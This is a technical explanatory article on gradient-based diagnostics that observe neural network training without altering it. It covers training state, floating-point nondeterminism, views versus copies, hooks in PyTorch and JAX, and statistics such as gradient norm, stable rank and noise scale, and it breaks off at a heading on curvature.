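# Monitoring neural network training without changing it: diagnostics computed from copied gradients

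## A training step and what it means to leave it unchanged

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the function does its job well. To see what happens during training, researchers add diagnostics, which are pieces of code that compute quantities describing the run. Many diagnostics start from the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to move each parameter. A shadow diagnostic copies the gradients that training has just produced, computes its statistics from the copies, and returns nothing to the training process. The run should then come out the same with the diagnostic on or off, but checking this requires an exact definition of "the same".

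The problem of measurement disturbing the thing it measures is older than machine learning, and engineers call it the probe effect. A multimeter or oscilloscope adds a little capacitance, resistance or inductance to a circuit, which can cause a fault in a sensitive circuit or make one disappear. Software has the same problem. Two parallel processes may block each other forever because of the exact moments at which they run. If a programmer adds code to watch them, the extra code can shift the timing and the deadlock disappears. Programmers call a bug that vanishes under inspection a heisenbug. The added code can have this effect without touching any of the program's data, because running it takes time.

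### One step

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, trained a network on addition modulo 97. Given two numbers from 0 to 96, the network must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. Half of the 9,409 possible pairs were used for training and half for testing. Each training step begins with a batch of 512 training pairs picked at random. In the forward pass, the network turns each pair into 97 scores, one for each possible answer. The loss is a single number computed from all these scores, and it is large when the correct answers score badly. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Finally, a rule called the optimizer turns the gradient into an update, which is the change made to the parameters. Truong's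 runs repeat this step 30,000 times.

The simplest optimizer is stochastic gradient descent, which moves each parameter against its gradient:

θ′ = θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is a parameter, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. Truong used AdamW, a common optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Its update can differ from the raw gradient in both direction and size. A diagnostic that copies the gradient therefore has only part of the information used to compute the update, and the optimizer stores the rest.

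In general form, a step is

s(t+1) = T(s(t), b(t))

where b(t) is the batch at step t, T is the whole procedure just described, and s(t) is the training state: everything else on which the next step depends. Guo (2026), in *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions*, writes AdamW training in nearly this way, with an extra term for the relative weight of two data sources.

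### What belongs to the training state

A training step depends on the optimizer's memory as well as on the parameters and the batch. Suppose a network has one parameter, equal to 2, and the optimizer keeps a memory m. At each step, the optimizer replaces m with 0.9m plus the new gradient, then changes the parameter by −0.1 times the new m. Two runs have the same parameter value and use the same batch, which gives a gradient of 1. In the first run m is 0, so the new memory is 1 and the parameter falls to 1.9. In the second, earlier batches left m at −2, so the new memory is −0.8 and the parameter rises to 2.08. Comparing only the parameters before this step would not have revealed any difference between the runs.

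The same is true of AdamW, which has a larger state. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) defines the state for a network with d parameters as 3d numbers, which are the parameters and two running averages for each. A disturbance to the averages alone does not change the parameters until an update uses it. Guo notes that if the state omits the averages, the parameters seem to depend on a hidden history.

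Optimizer memory is only one of the extra entries.

| Part of the state | What it holds | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The adjustable numbers | The forward and backward passes |
| Optimizer memory | Averages of past gradients and a step count | The size and direction of the update |
| Learning-rate schedule | The current place in a plan for changing η | The length of the step |
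| Random-generator states | The current position of each source of pseudo-random numbers | The next shuffle of the data, and any random operation inside the network |
| Data position | The current pass through the data, the place within it, and any leftover data | The next batch |
| Buffers | Numbers that the network stores but the optimizer does not adjust, such as running means of its internal signals | Later values of the buffers, and often the network's output in testing |
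| Loss scale | A factor that enlarges the loss so that small gradients do not round to zero in low-precision arithmetic | Which gradients survive rounding, and whether the program skips an update |

Engineers deal with this list whenever they have to stop a run and resume it. *CropCop* (2026) describes a plant-disease model trained on a service with session limits. The state saved for resuming covers every row of the table, though it doesn't list the buffers separately, and also includes a moving average of the parameters and a fingerprint of the configuration. In the tutorial *Saving and Loading Models*, the developers of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, likewise tell users who want to resume to save more than the model. The data position can itself have several parts. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) built a language model whose training outsiders can replay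 step by step. To record the position, they save the number of documents consumed from each source, the number of passes through each source, the exact state of the generator that mixes the sources, and the text left over from the last batch.

A diagnostic can disturb the generator states without changing any parameter. A pseudo-random generator produces a fixed sequence from a starting number, the seed, and each draw advances it one place. Any random operation therefore changes what all later operations on the same generator receive, as *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) notes in explaining why its training code resets the generator. Some draws are easy to miss. For example, PyTorch's function for approximating the main directions of a matrix, which a diagnostic might well compute, uses random numbers internally, according to PyTorch's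 *Reproducibility* (2026).

Equal summary numbers also don't establish that two training states are equal, because networks with the same loss and overall parameter size can respond differently to later training. Truong took saved points from training and tripled the weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters towards zero, for 200 steps. He compared the test loss 500 steps after each saved point with that of an undisturbed continuation. The response varied little between repeats from the same saved point relative to the spread between saved points, with a reliability of 0.934 out of 1. Fifteen other statistics of the network and optimizer predicted part of the response that the loss and overall parameter size did not. This second finding is less certain, because Truong chose the statistics partly using the same data.

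### Rounding and the order of addition

Because of rounding, the same state and batch may give different results on real hardware, even though writing a step as a function T suggests that the result is always the same.

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, representable numbers are 8 apart, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the sum in brackets rounds back to 100,000,000 before the subtraction. Combining the same three numbers in a different order, as (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, gives 1.

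A training step contains many sums, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits each one across many workers. If the workers add their parts to the total as they finish, the order of addition depends on timing, and the order affects rounding. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *P1000 vs T1000, same driver, different behaviour* describes a case in which one worker adds 32 million and many others add 1 each. The total is 33 million if the ones are added first, and 32 million if the large number is. Typical discrepancies are far smaller. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) reports that shuffling lists of a million 64-bit numbers changed their totals by a few parts in a quadrillion. In training, though, each step starts from the rounded result of the one before, so small differences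 can accumulate.

Programmers can remove this variation by fixing the order in which numbers are added. NVIDIA offers a summation routine that always combines numbers in the same tree-shaped pattern, so the same GPU returns the same bits every time. PyTorch has an optional deterministic mode that covers many operations. In three of its four implementations of attention, a central operation in language models, the backward pass is non-deterministic unless the user asks otherwise, so the same parameters and the same batch can yield gradients that differ in their last digits. Determinism on one machine doesn't guarantee that different machines will agree. Software normally picks its summation method to suit the hardware and the shape of the matrices, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes. Donaghy and colleagues had to write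 their own library of operations to get identical bits from different types of processor. One deterministic machine is enough to compare a run with and without a diagnostic.

### Three standards of "unchanged"

A researcher who reports that a diagnostic left training unchanged may mean any of three things.

The diagnostic makes **no writes** to the training state, meaning that no line of its code changes a parameter, a running average, a generator or anything else in the table above. One can check this by reading the code.

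**Bitwise identity** means that two runs started from the same state on the same machine, one with the diagnostic and one without, agree in every stored bit of the state at every step. This is a claim about particular runs, and it makes sense only if the program is exactly repeatable. Truong checked this before measuring anything by running a stretch of training twice from early, middle and late points. The parameters, optimizer state and raw output scores all had to match bit for bit. Matching accuracy would not have been enough, because runs that have diverged can still have the same accuracy after rounding.

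A diagnostic leaves training unchanged **in distribution** if, over many runs with different seeds, the outcomes vary in the same way with it as without it. Anyone making this claim has to name the outcomes, because a diagnostic might leave the average final accuracy unchanged but make the network take longer to reach it.

A diagnostic can break bitwise identity even if it writes nothing to the training state. According to NVIDIA's *CUBLAS Library*, the manual for a standard set of matrix routines, a given version of the library produces the same bits on every run on the same type of GPU, but this guarantee doesn't hold when several CUDA streams are active. A stream is a queue of GPU work, and separate streams can run at the same time. When more than one is active, the library may switch to a different internal implementation, which may add numbers in a different order. If a diagnostic processes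 its copied gradients in its own stream to save time, it may therefore change the last digits of the next training gradient. NVIDIA lists remedies, such as giving each stream its own working memory.

Convolutions, the basic operation of many image networks, give a diagnostic a second way to change training. PyTorch can time several convolution algorithms at the start of a run and keep the fastest, and noise in the timing can change which one it picks. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *What is the differenc between cudnn.deterministic and .cudnn.benchmark?* points out that other work on the same machine can also affect the choice. Both mechanisms are software forms of the probe effect. The documentation establishes that they exist but doesn't measure how often a diagnostic triggers them.

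A diagnostic can also write to the training state and still leave the run bitwise identical. If a faulty diagnostic adds a billionth to a parameter equal to 1, 32-bit rounding removes the change. In another run, where the parameter happens to be near zero, the same fault would change its value. A bitwise match shows only that the compared runs were unchanged, and the code may still contain a write that those runs did not expose.

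Having the same distribution of outcomes is a weaker condition than bitwise identity. Runs that match bit for bit from every seed have the same distribution of outcomes, but runs can differ individually and still have the same distribution. For example, a diagnostic might draw one number from the generator that training uses to shuffle its data, which changes every later batch. The new batches are as random as the old ones, so the average over many runs should stay the same. That may be good enough for a researcher who cares only about typical accuracy, but it doesn't help someone studying one particular run, because the run they observe is not the one that would have happened without the diagnostic.

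Runs vary even without a diagnostic, and this noise floor also limits evidence about distributions. In one industrial system, parallel data-loading workers finished at varying times, so batches arrived in a different order each run. *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026) reports that a standard measure of precision shifted by about 0.5% between runs with identical settings, and by about 0.13% after engineers made the order consistent and made other changes to stabilize training. Before these changes, a comparison of two runs could easily have missed a 0.2% drop in precision caused by a diagnostic.

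### In-line, shadow and checkpoint diagnostics

Several diagnostics in this field are used to detect grokking, a sudden, late rise in test accuracy. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small tables of arithmetic-like operations and found that some went from chance to perfect performance on unseen examples well after they had fitted the training examples. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression and other simpler models. Grokking suits the study of diagnostics because it happens at an identifiable point in training, so one can check whether a diagnostic's reading changes before that point or whether the diagnostic itself changes when grokking happens. Some authors use the term more loosely. In a task with only four possible inputs, where training and test data are the same, "grokking" can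 mean only that learning was abrupt.

An in-line diagnostic feeds its output into the parameter update. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) spreads large gradient values across the parameters with a procedure borrowed from earthquake models, and the optimizer then uses the altered gradient. Such a diagnostic changes the state by design, so the only standard it can still meet is leaving the distribution unchanged.

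A shadow diagnostic runs on a copy of the gradient, while the original gradient updates the parameters. Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, ran the same earthquake procedure on copied gradients and used the raw gradients for the update. This design is meant to write nothing to the training state, but whether training also stays bitwise identical depends on the generators, streams and summation orders described above.

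Researchers can also run diagnostics after training on saved checkpoints, which are copies of the network stored during training. In *DecomPose*, Gao, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the position of objects and saved a copy after every pass through the data. Once training had finished, they computed gradients from each copy without updating any parameters. The diagnostic cannot affect the finished run, but it has to compute new gradients on examples chosen for the purpose, which may differ from the gradients used to update the network during training.

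Whichever design researchers use, a diagnostic can still affect the result through their own decisions. If a researcher uses a diagnostic to choose which checkpoint to report, the published network depends on that diagnostic even though the code never passed it to the update. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) explicitly rules out using its diagnostics to select checkpoints or control training, and a separate audit checks that the random-number streams used in training stayed the same.

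## Why a copied gradient should not affect training

A shadow diagnostic should leave training unchanged, by a short proof by induction. If runs with and without the diagnostic agree at the start, and agreement at one step guarantees agreement at the next, they agree throughout. Most of the work is checking that a real program meets these conditions.

### The induction

A diagnostic reads the gradient partway through a step, so it helps to split the training procedure T in two. The forward and backward passes, G, compute a gradient from the state and the batch. The optimizer step, U, then produces the next state:

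g(t) = G(s(t), b(t))

s(t+1) = U(s(t), g(t))

The data position and the random-generator states belong to s(t), so two runs in the same state also pick the same batch. (The forward pass may change some buffers too, and U here includes that change.)

The diagnostic D runs between these two lines. It may keep some memory of its own, d(t), such as a running average of its readings:

d(t+1) = D(d(t), copy of g(t))

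Run A has no diagnostic and run B has one, but both start in the same state. If they are in the same state at step t, they use the same batch, and G gives both the same gradient. The diagnostic in run B changes only d, so U receives the same state and gradient in both runs and produces the same next state. By induction, the states are bit-for-bit identical at every step.

The proof holds whatever statistic D computes, even a worthless one, so it doesn't show whether D's readings mean anything.

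Computer scientists who prove programs correct use similar reasoning. In *The Spirit of Ghost Code*, Filliâtre, Gondelman and Paskevich (2016) study "ghost code", which programmers add to a program only to help prove things about it. In one example, they give a program that computes Fibonacci numbers an extra argument that records its position in the sequence. This makes the proof easier but doesn't affect the answer. They prove that erasing ghost code doesn't change a program's outcome if the ghost code always finishes, never modifies regular data and never raises an error that escapes into regular code, and if regular code never uses the ghost code's results. Their proof matches the steps of the full program with those of the erased one.

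The conditions about errors and finishing are easy to forget with diagnostics. If a diagnostic crashes at step t, or fills the GPU's memory with copies, the run stops and there is no next state to compare. Filliâtre and colleagues also point out that if two pieces of data differ only in a ghost part, a test of whether they are equal gives one answer before the ghost code is removed and another afterwards. Storing a diagnostic's readings in the optimizer's memory can cause the same problem, because any code that processes everything in that memory will also process the readings.

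Some tools check the conditions automatically. The verifier described in Viper's *Ghost code* rejects a program in which a ghost statement assigns to a normal variable. Ordinary Python training code has no such check, so whoever writes a diagnostic has to check by hand that the conditions hold.

### The premises

For a neural network, the requirement that D changes only its own memory, and that G and U are the same functions in both runs, comes down to five premises:

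1. The diagnostic's copy of the gradient occupies its own memory.
2. The diagnostic writes to no parameter and no gradient, and the optimizer never reads its output.
3. Every random generator is back in its earlier state when the diagnostic finishes.
4. So are the network's mode (training or testing) and its buffers.
5. T executes the same arithmetic with the diagnostic as without it.

A diagnostic that draws from the same random number generator as training can change the numbers training receives. With seed 0, the global generator of NumPy, a numerical library for Python, produces 0.549, 0.715 and 0.603 as its first three numbers, according to JAX's *Pseudorandom numbers*. If a diagnostic draws one number before training does, training starts with 0.715 instead of 0.549. To avoid this, the diagnostic can save the generator's state and restore it afterwards, or use a separate generator.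 Saving one state may not be enough, because PyTorch, Python and NumPy each have their own generator, and some libraries create more.

A diagnostic that runs the network on extra examples can change the network's mode and buffers. Many networks contain batch normalization, which rescales internal signals and, in training mode, updates buffers that hold the signals' running means. An extra forward pass in training mode changes those means. If the diagnostic switches to testing mode to avoid this and doesn't switch back, the rest of the training run uses the wrong mode. A statistic computed only from copied gradients avoids both problems because computing it doesn't require running the network.

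An extra backward pass can change the gradients that the optimizer uses. PyTorch's usual backward call adds each new gradient to the one already stored for a parameter, so if a diagnostic makes this call before the optimizer step, the optimizer uses the sum of two gradients.

### The diagnostic in pseudocode

A shadow diagnostic fits into the training loop like this:

```
for each training step:
    batch = next batch
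    clear the stored gradients
    loss = forward pass on batch
    gradient = backward pass from loss

    saved = states of all random generators
    copy = true copy of gradient
    reading = statistic(copy)
    write reading to a log
    restore the random generators from saved

    optimizer step using gradient
```

Deleting the middle block leaves an ordinary training loop. A search of the code can confirm that the names "copy" and "reading" appear only in that block and that the optimizer uses "gradient". However, two names can refer to the same memory, so that changing one also changes the other, and a search for the names will not reveal this.

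### Views and copies

PyTorch calls an array of numbers a tensor. The numbers are in a block of memory called the storage, and the tensor describes how to read them. Two tensors can share one storage, making each a view of the same numbers.

The function detach returns a view that is disconnected from the graph, PyTorch's record of the operations that it needs for computing derivatives. PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach* states that the new tensor shares its storage with the original and that in-place changes to either appear in both. The function clone puts the numbers in a new memory location, but the copy stays connected to the graph, as PyTorch's *torch.clone* explains. A shadow diagnostic normally needs both separate memory and disconnection from the graph, so programmers use detach and clone together, in either order.

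A post in the forum thread *What’s the difference between Tensor.clone.detach()* compares the memory used by detach alone with that used by clone and detach together. A matrix of 100 million numbers takes 0.4 GB on the GPU. The total stays at 0.4 GB after detach, but rises to 0.7 GB after clone and detach (the figures are rounded). In another thread, *Clone and detach in v0.4.0*, a user asks why detach doesn't make a copy. The reply is that most people never modify the detached tensor, so copying would slow their programs down for no benefit.

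To see what a shared gradient can do, take a network with one parameter equal to 1, a gradient of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.1. Plain gradient descent should give

1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96

Suppose the diagnostic studies only the gradient's direction, and so divides it by its own size, which turns 0.4 into 1. If it does this in place on a detached view, the training gradient becomes 1 as well, and the optimizer computes

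1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.90

The program continues without raising an error. The fault occurs only when the code both takes a view instead of a copy and divides it in place. Dividing a true copy in place leaves the original at 0.4, and so does dividing a view and storing the result in new memory.

The loss curve might not reveal the fault either. Suppose the loss is 0.2θ², which has a gradient of 0.4 at the starting point θ = 1 and is lowest at θ = 0. After ten steps, θ is about 0.66 in the correct run. In the faulty run, which moves θ by 0.1 at every step, it is about 0. The faulty run therefore has the lower loss, and anyone judging by the loss would prefer it.

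With AdamW, the same fault can go unnoticed for one step. AdamW divides an average of past gradients by the square root of an average of their squares. On the first step, after AdamW's standard correction for limited history, this gives 0.4 ÷ 0.4 in the correct run and 1 ÷ 1 in the faulty one. Ignoring weight decay, the parameter moves to about 0.90 in both runs. But the two optimizers store different averages, so later updates can differ.

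A diagnostic that only reads gradients can use a view of them without affecting training, but its results may be wrong if it reads the view too late. For example, if the training loop clears old gradients by overwriting them with zeros, a view saved earlier will contain zeros too. A true copy keeps the original values, and changes to it don't affect training.

### What a hook may do

Programmers can also copy gradients inside a hook, a function that the framework calls during the forward or backward pass. A hook registered with PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.register_hook* receives the tensor's gradient each time PyTorch computes it. The hook should not modify this argument, but it can return a new gradient, which PyTorch uses in place of the original. In the documentation's example, the hook returns twice its argument, so a gradient of (1, 2, 3) becomes (2, 4, 6).

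Making a true copy is therefore not enough. In the earlier example of a parameter equal to 1, a hook could clone the gradient of 0.4, normalise the clone to 1 and return it. The parameter would still end up at 0.90, even though the hook did not modify its argument. A hook meant only to read should return None, as a Python function does when it has no return statement.

In-line methods use this replacement deliberately. In the PyTorch forum thread *Status of register_backward_hook*, Proud asked how to stop some of a layer's weights from training. Alban D replied with a hook that clones the gradient, sets chosen entries of the clone to zero and returns the clone. The same hook would not affect training if it did not return the clone.

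In MindSpore, a framework developed by Huawei, a hook must return a gradient, not None, so a shadow diagnostic must return its argument unchanged.

PyTorch also has a much less restricted hook. According to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.register_post_accumulate_grad_hook*, it runs after PyTorch has added the new gradient to the stored one, receives the parameter itself, and may change both the parameter and its gradient in place. The documentation's example performs a full gradient-descent update inside the hook. Three parameters start at 0 with gradients of 1, 2 and 3, and end the backward pass at −0.01, −0.02 and −0.03.

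The pseudocode above does not describe a training program that works this way, because the update has already happened by the time the backward pass ends. An extra backward pass is also more dangerous here, because a second call to the usual backward function runs the hook again and takes an extra training step.

The order of hooks affects what a diagnostic records. PyTorch runs hooks of the same type on a tensor in the order the program registered them, and later hooks receive the gradient with any changes that earlier ones made. If another hook halves a gradient of 0.4, a diagnostic registered before it records 0.4 and one registered after it records 0.2. Neither diagnostic disturbs training, but two researchers could report different numbers for what they both call the gradient. Their numbers could also differ when a program adds up gradients from several small batches before each update,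 because the basic hook receives each batch's contribution separately, while the hook that runs after accumulation can read the running total.

### Frameworks built on pure functions

JAX, a numerical framework developed at Google, guarantees some of the premises. It is designed for pure functions, whose output depends only on their inputs and which change nothing else. Its ordinary arrays are immutable, so trying to update one in place produces an error. In the worked example, dividing the gradient by its size therefore creates a new array, and the original remains 0.4.

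A JAX training step written in this style takes the state as an input and returns a new state, much like the function T. The state includes the running means. A diagnostic that runs the network on extra examples can discard the updated means, so the training step never receives them.

In JAX, a diagnostic can also draw random numbers without changing the ones training draws. JAX's standard design has no hidden global generator. Each random function takes an explicit key and leaves it unmodified, so drawing twice with the same key gives the same number twice. However, a diagnostic that reuses one of training's keys can give a misleading result, because its random numbers may be correlated with training's.

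JAX also lets a running program send values to a Python function through debug.callback. JAX's *External callbacks* explains that this function cannot return a value to the program. JAX may drop, duplicate or reorder the calls, so the log can have missing or repeated readings even if training is intact. Because the function is ordinary Python, it can still affect training through state that JAX does not control. For example, if it draws from NumPy's global generator and the data loader uses the same generator, the next batches will change.

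Newer features let programmers give up some of these guarantees. JAX's guide *Ref* describes mutable arrays, which a function can write to in place. JAX restricts their use so that two references cannot point to the same memory. For example, a program cannot pass the same Ref twice to a compiled function. The guide includes a recipe for saving gradients during the backward pass, which stores the gradient in a Ref and then returns it unchanged. As with a PyTorch hook, the programmer is responsible for the return value. If the recipe returned a normalised gradient, the rest of the backward pass would use it.

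Mutable arrays also make a conventional random generator possible. *JEP 28845* (jakevdp, 2025) proposes an optional one for JAX that increments a counter with every draw. It warns that replacing one layer with another that draws differently would change the random numbers of all later layers. A diagnostic that shared the generator would also change the random numbers drawn after it.

### The arithmetic that actually runs

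Even strictly pure code doesn't guarantee that T executes the same arithmetic. According to JAX's *Compiled prints and breakpoints*, adding a debug print changes the program that JAX gives to its compiler, XLA, and this can change the numerical results. XLA often fuses operations, computing several in one pass without storing the values in between. In the documentation's example, a layer multiplies its input by weights, adds a constant and sets negative values to zero. XLA may be able to do all of this without storing the sum. Printing the sum forces the program to store it, and XLA may then group the operations differently.

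JAX's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* gives an idea of the size of such effects. The logarithm of the square root of π comes out as 0.572365 without compilation and 0.5723649 with it. In exact arithmetic, log √x equals ½ log x, so a compiler can skip the square root, but the two forms can round differently. This example compares compiled and uncompiled code, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding a diagnostic.

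The induction fails in such a case because it assumes that both runs compute the gradient with the same function G. If the compiler treats the program with the diagnostic differently, run B uses a slightly different function G′, and equal states no longer guarantee equal gradients. The proof about ghost code avoids this problem by using an idealised language. The language that Filliâtre and colleagues define has whole numbers and true-or-false values, executes steps in a fixed order, and gives each arithmetic operation one fixed result. It has no floating-point rounding that a compiler could change by reordering operations.

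Numerical libraries can cause the same problem even when the compiler changes nothing. NVIDIA warns that the same matrix routine with the same inputs may return different bits if the number of threads changes, or if a matrix has a different leading dimension, which is the spacing between its rows or columns in memory. A diagnostic that changes how the program lays out a matrix could therefore change the last digits of a product.

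Installing a diagnostic can also change the libraries that training uses. According to a reply in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a new version of NVIDIA's matrix library may change its internal programs or how it chooses among them. If a diagnostic needs a package that upgrades the library, comparing the new run with an older one measures the combined effect of the upgrade and the diagnostic.

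Finally, a diagnostic may expose a mistake that was already in the training code. PyTorch can allocate memory without clearing its old contents. According to PyTorch's documentation, using such memory as an input is invalid when determinism is needed, but nothing prevents a program from doing it. A diagnostic that makes and discards copies changes what is left in memory, so a faulty training program could read different values. PyTorch's deterministic mode removes this source of variation by default, by filling such memory with a known value. Without that protection, runs with and without the diagnostic could still differ even if its code follows every rule about copies and hooks, so one has to run the program both ways and compare the stored bits.

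## What is computed from copied gradients, and what it costs

The induction works for any statistic, so it doesn't help in choosing one. The choice largely determines the overhead. Some statistics need only the gradient that training has just produced, while others need separate gradients for single examples or processors, or extra backward passes.

### Statistics of one gradient

The most common statistic is the gradient norm, which is the gradient's length:

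‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²)

If a network has two parameters and its gradient is (3, 4), the norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. The training code behind *The Order Is The Message* (2026) logs the norm of the whole gradient and of each layer's part, along with the largest and average absolute values of the entries. A histogram of the entries keeps more detail, because a gradient with a few large entries can have the same norm as one with many small entries.

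Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients, often those of successive steps:

cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If one gradient is (3, 4) and the next is (4, 3), their cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A next gradient of (40, 30) would give the same value, because the cosine doesn't depend on length.

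Comparing successive steps requires keeping an old gradient in memory, which takes a lot of space for a large network. The method in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) uses less memory because it records gradient entries for only up to 200,000 parameters, picked at random before training. It records them after the backward pass and before the optimizer step, for at most 40 batches in each pass through the data. At four bytes per number, each record takes at most 0.8 MB, however large the network is. The earthquake procedure that Wang ran on copied gradients also needs only the gradient that training has already computed.

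If a layer's weights form a matrix, so does its gradient, and one can ask how many directions it spreads over. The stable rank of a matrix M is

stable rank = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²

The numerator is the sum of the squares of all the entries. In the denominator, ‖M‖₂ is the most that M can stretch a vector of length 1. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) has a Frobenius norm of 5 and a stable rank of 25/16, or about 1.6. The matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 0) has the same Frobenius norm, but its stable rank is 25/25 = 1 because its rows all lie along one direction.

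### A test of stable rank

Antil and Verma (2025), in *Randomized Matrix Sketching for Neural Network Training and Gradient Monitoring*, used stable rank to tell a healthy network from a faulty one. Both had 16 layers and were trained to recognise handwritten digits. The healthy network exceeded 95% accuracy within 10 passes through the data and had a stable rank of 9.0. The faulty one stayed at 10–11%, no better than guessing, and had a stable rank of 2.9.

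These numbers are hard to interpret because Antil and Verma measured them on a sketch, a small random summary of a large matrix. They multiply a layer's activations (its output signals for a batch) by a random matrix with nine columns and keep a running average of the result. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, the sketch has 1,024 rows and nine columns, so its stable rank cannot exceed 9. The healthy network's stable rank was at this limit. But a matrix of the same shape filled with random noise would have a stable rank between 7 and 8, so a high value doesn't establish that a network is learning.

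The sketch also summarises activations, not gradients. The gradient of a layer's weights combines the activations entering the layer with an error signal passed back from later layers. If the error signal shrinks to zero, the gradient vanishes, but the activations can stay large. The paper's estimate of the gradient norm has the same problem, because it also comes from a sketch of activations.

Antil and Verma's example doesn't test their claim that their measurements can detect failures that loss curves miss, because an accuracy of 10% had already revealed the fault. They also describe the faulty network as having tanh units and small initial weights in one passage, but ReLU units and a strong negative bias in another, so it is unclear which fault produced the value of 2.9.

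How much memory the sketches save depends on what they are compared with. They take 1.7 MB however long the run lasts, while storing the gradients of all 16 layers after each of five passes through the data takes 320 MB, or 64 MB per pass. But a diagnostic that computes a norm or stable rank immediately and then discards its copy doesn't need that much storage either.

Sketching can change training, depending on how it is used. In one mode, which is an in-line method, the program reconstructs activations from the sketches and uses them to compute the training gradient. This lowered accuracy on the digits from 98% to 93–95%. In the monitoring-only mode, ordinary backpropagation computes the updates, and hooks only accumulate the sketches. Antil and Verma describe this mode for networks that solve a physics equation. Runs with and without sketches all reached a relative error of 0.31, and the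 sketches added 0.57 MB of memory. By construction this mode should not affect the updates, but errors that match to two digits don't show that the runs were bitwise identical. Antil and Verma do not state which mode they used for the healthy and faulty networks. The method also draws random matrices, and its adaptive version draws new ones whenever it changes the size of the sketch, so the earlier precautions about random generators apply.

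### Gradients of single examples

Training uses the average gradient over a batch, which doesn't show how much the gradients of individual examples differ. For example, the gradient (3, 4) could be the average of four examples with gradients (9, 4), (−3, 4), (3, 10) and (3, −2). The second and fourth gradients each have the opposite sign to the average for one parameter.

The gradient noise scale measures this disagreement:

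noise scale = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

Here G is the average gradient over all possible training examples, and tr(Σ) is the average squared distance of a single example's gradient from G. The noise scale is the batch size at which the random error in the batch gradient is typically as large as G. A larger batch gives a much better estimate of G when the batch size is well below the noise scale, but helps little when it is well above.

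In practice, one has to estimate both parts from a batch. Each of the four gradients lies at a distance of 6 from the average, so the squared distances add up to 144. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of examples, gives 48 as the estimate of tr(Σ). Dividing this by 5² gives a noise scale of 1.9. But noise also lengthens the batch gradient, so 25 overestimates ‖G‖² by about 48/4 = 12. Correcting for this gives a noise scale of 48/13, or about 3.7. Two programs can therefore report values that differ by about a factor of two for the same gradients if only one of them makes the correction.

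An ordinary backward pass stores only the combined gradient, so computing the noise scale requires extra code to obtain each example's gradient. *COCKPIT* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) presents a PyTorch tool built around such code. The tool plots the gradient norm, histograms of single-example gradient entries, and three measures of how widely the single-example gradients scatter around their average, one of which is closely related to the noise scale. It can also display curvature.

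Schneider and colleagues demonstrated the dashboard on faults they introduced themselves. In one case, they gave a network raw pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of values from 0 to 1. The images looked identical on screen, but the gradient histogram was far too wide. In another, they replaced a network's ReLU units with sigmoid units, which made it train badly. Histograms of the whole gradient looked similar for both versions, but separate histograms for each layer showed that several layers of the sigmoid network had gradients close to zero. These examples show what such faults look like on the dashboard, but not how often users would notice them in real projects.

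For each step, the tool also fits a parabola to the loss and reports where the step landed on it: −1 is the starting point, 0 is the bottom of the parabola, and 1 is the point on the far side at the same height as the start. This reading is easy to misinterpret because 0 is not necessarily best. On the problems that Schneider and colleagues tried, all the good runs had a median above 0, so they usually overshot the bottom.

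### Gradients of single workers

Large training jobs divide each batch among several processors, called workers. Each worker computes a gradient from its own examples. The workers then average their gradients so that they all make the same update. Suppose one worker has the first and third examples from the batch of four, and another has the second and fourth. The workers' gradients are (6, 7) and (0, 1), with norms of 9.2 and 1 and a cosine of 0.76. The average is still (3, 4), which doesn't show how much the two gradients differ.

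*Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the workers before they average their gradients. It uses the standard deviation of the workers' losses, the standard deviation of their gradient norms (4.1 in the example) and the average cosine between gradients over all pairs of workers. Li, Luo and colleagues trained a billion-parameter language model on instruction-following examples with eight workers, in three settings: all workers shared a random seed, one worker had a different seed, or every worker had its own. The spread of losses and gradient norms was smallest with a shared seed and largest when every seed differed.

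The experiment's design partly explains that result, because the seeds also control how the workers shuffle and divide the data. If each worker shuffles differently, their shares can overlap and may leave out some examples. Li and colleagues describe the disagreement as hidden behind smooth average loss curves, but they also report larger deviations in the loss curves when seeds differed, so ordinary monitoring might have given some warning. They state that the workers' gradients also agreed less in direction, but their results section contains no cosine values.

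Their code reads the gradients in a communication hook, just before the workers average them. In PyTorch, such a hook replaces the default averaging step and must return the averaged gradients, so a mistake in it can change the update.

### Curvature

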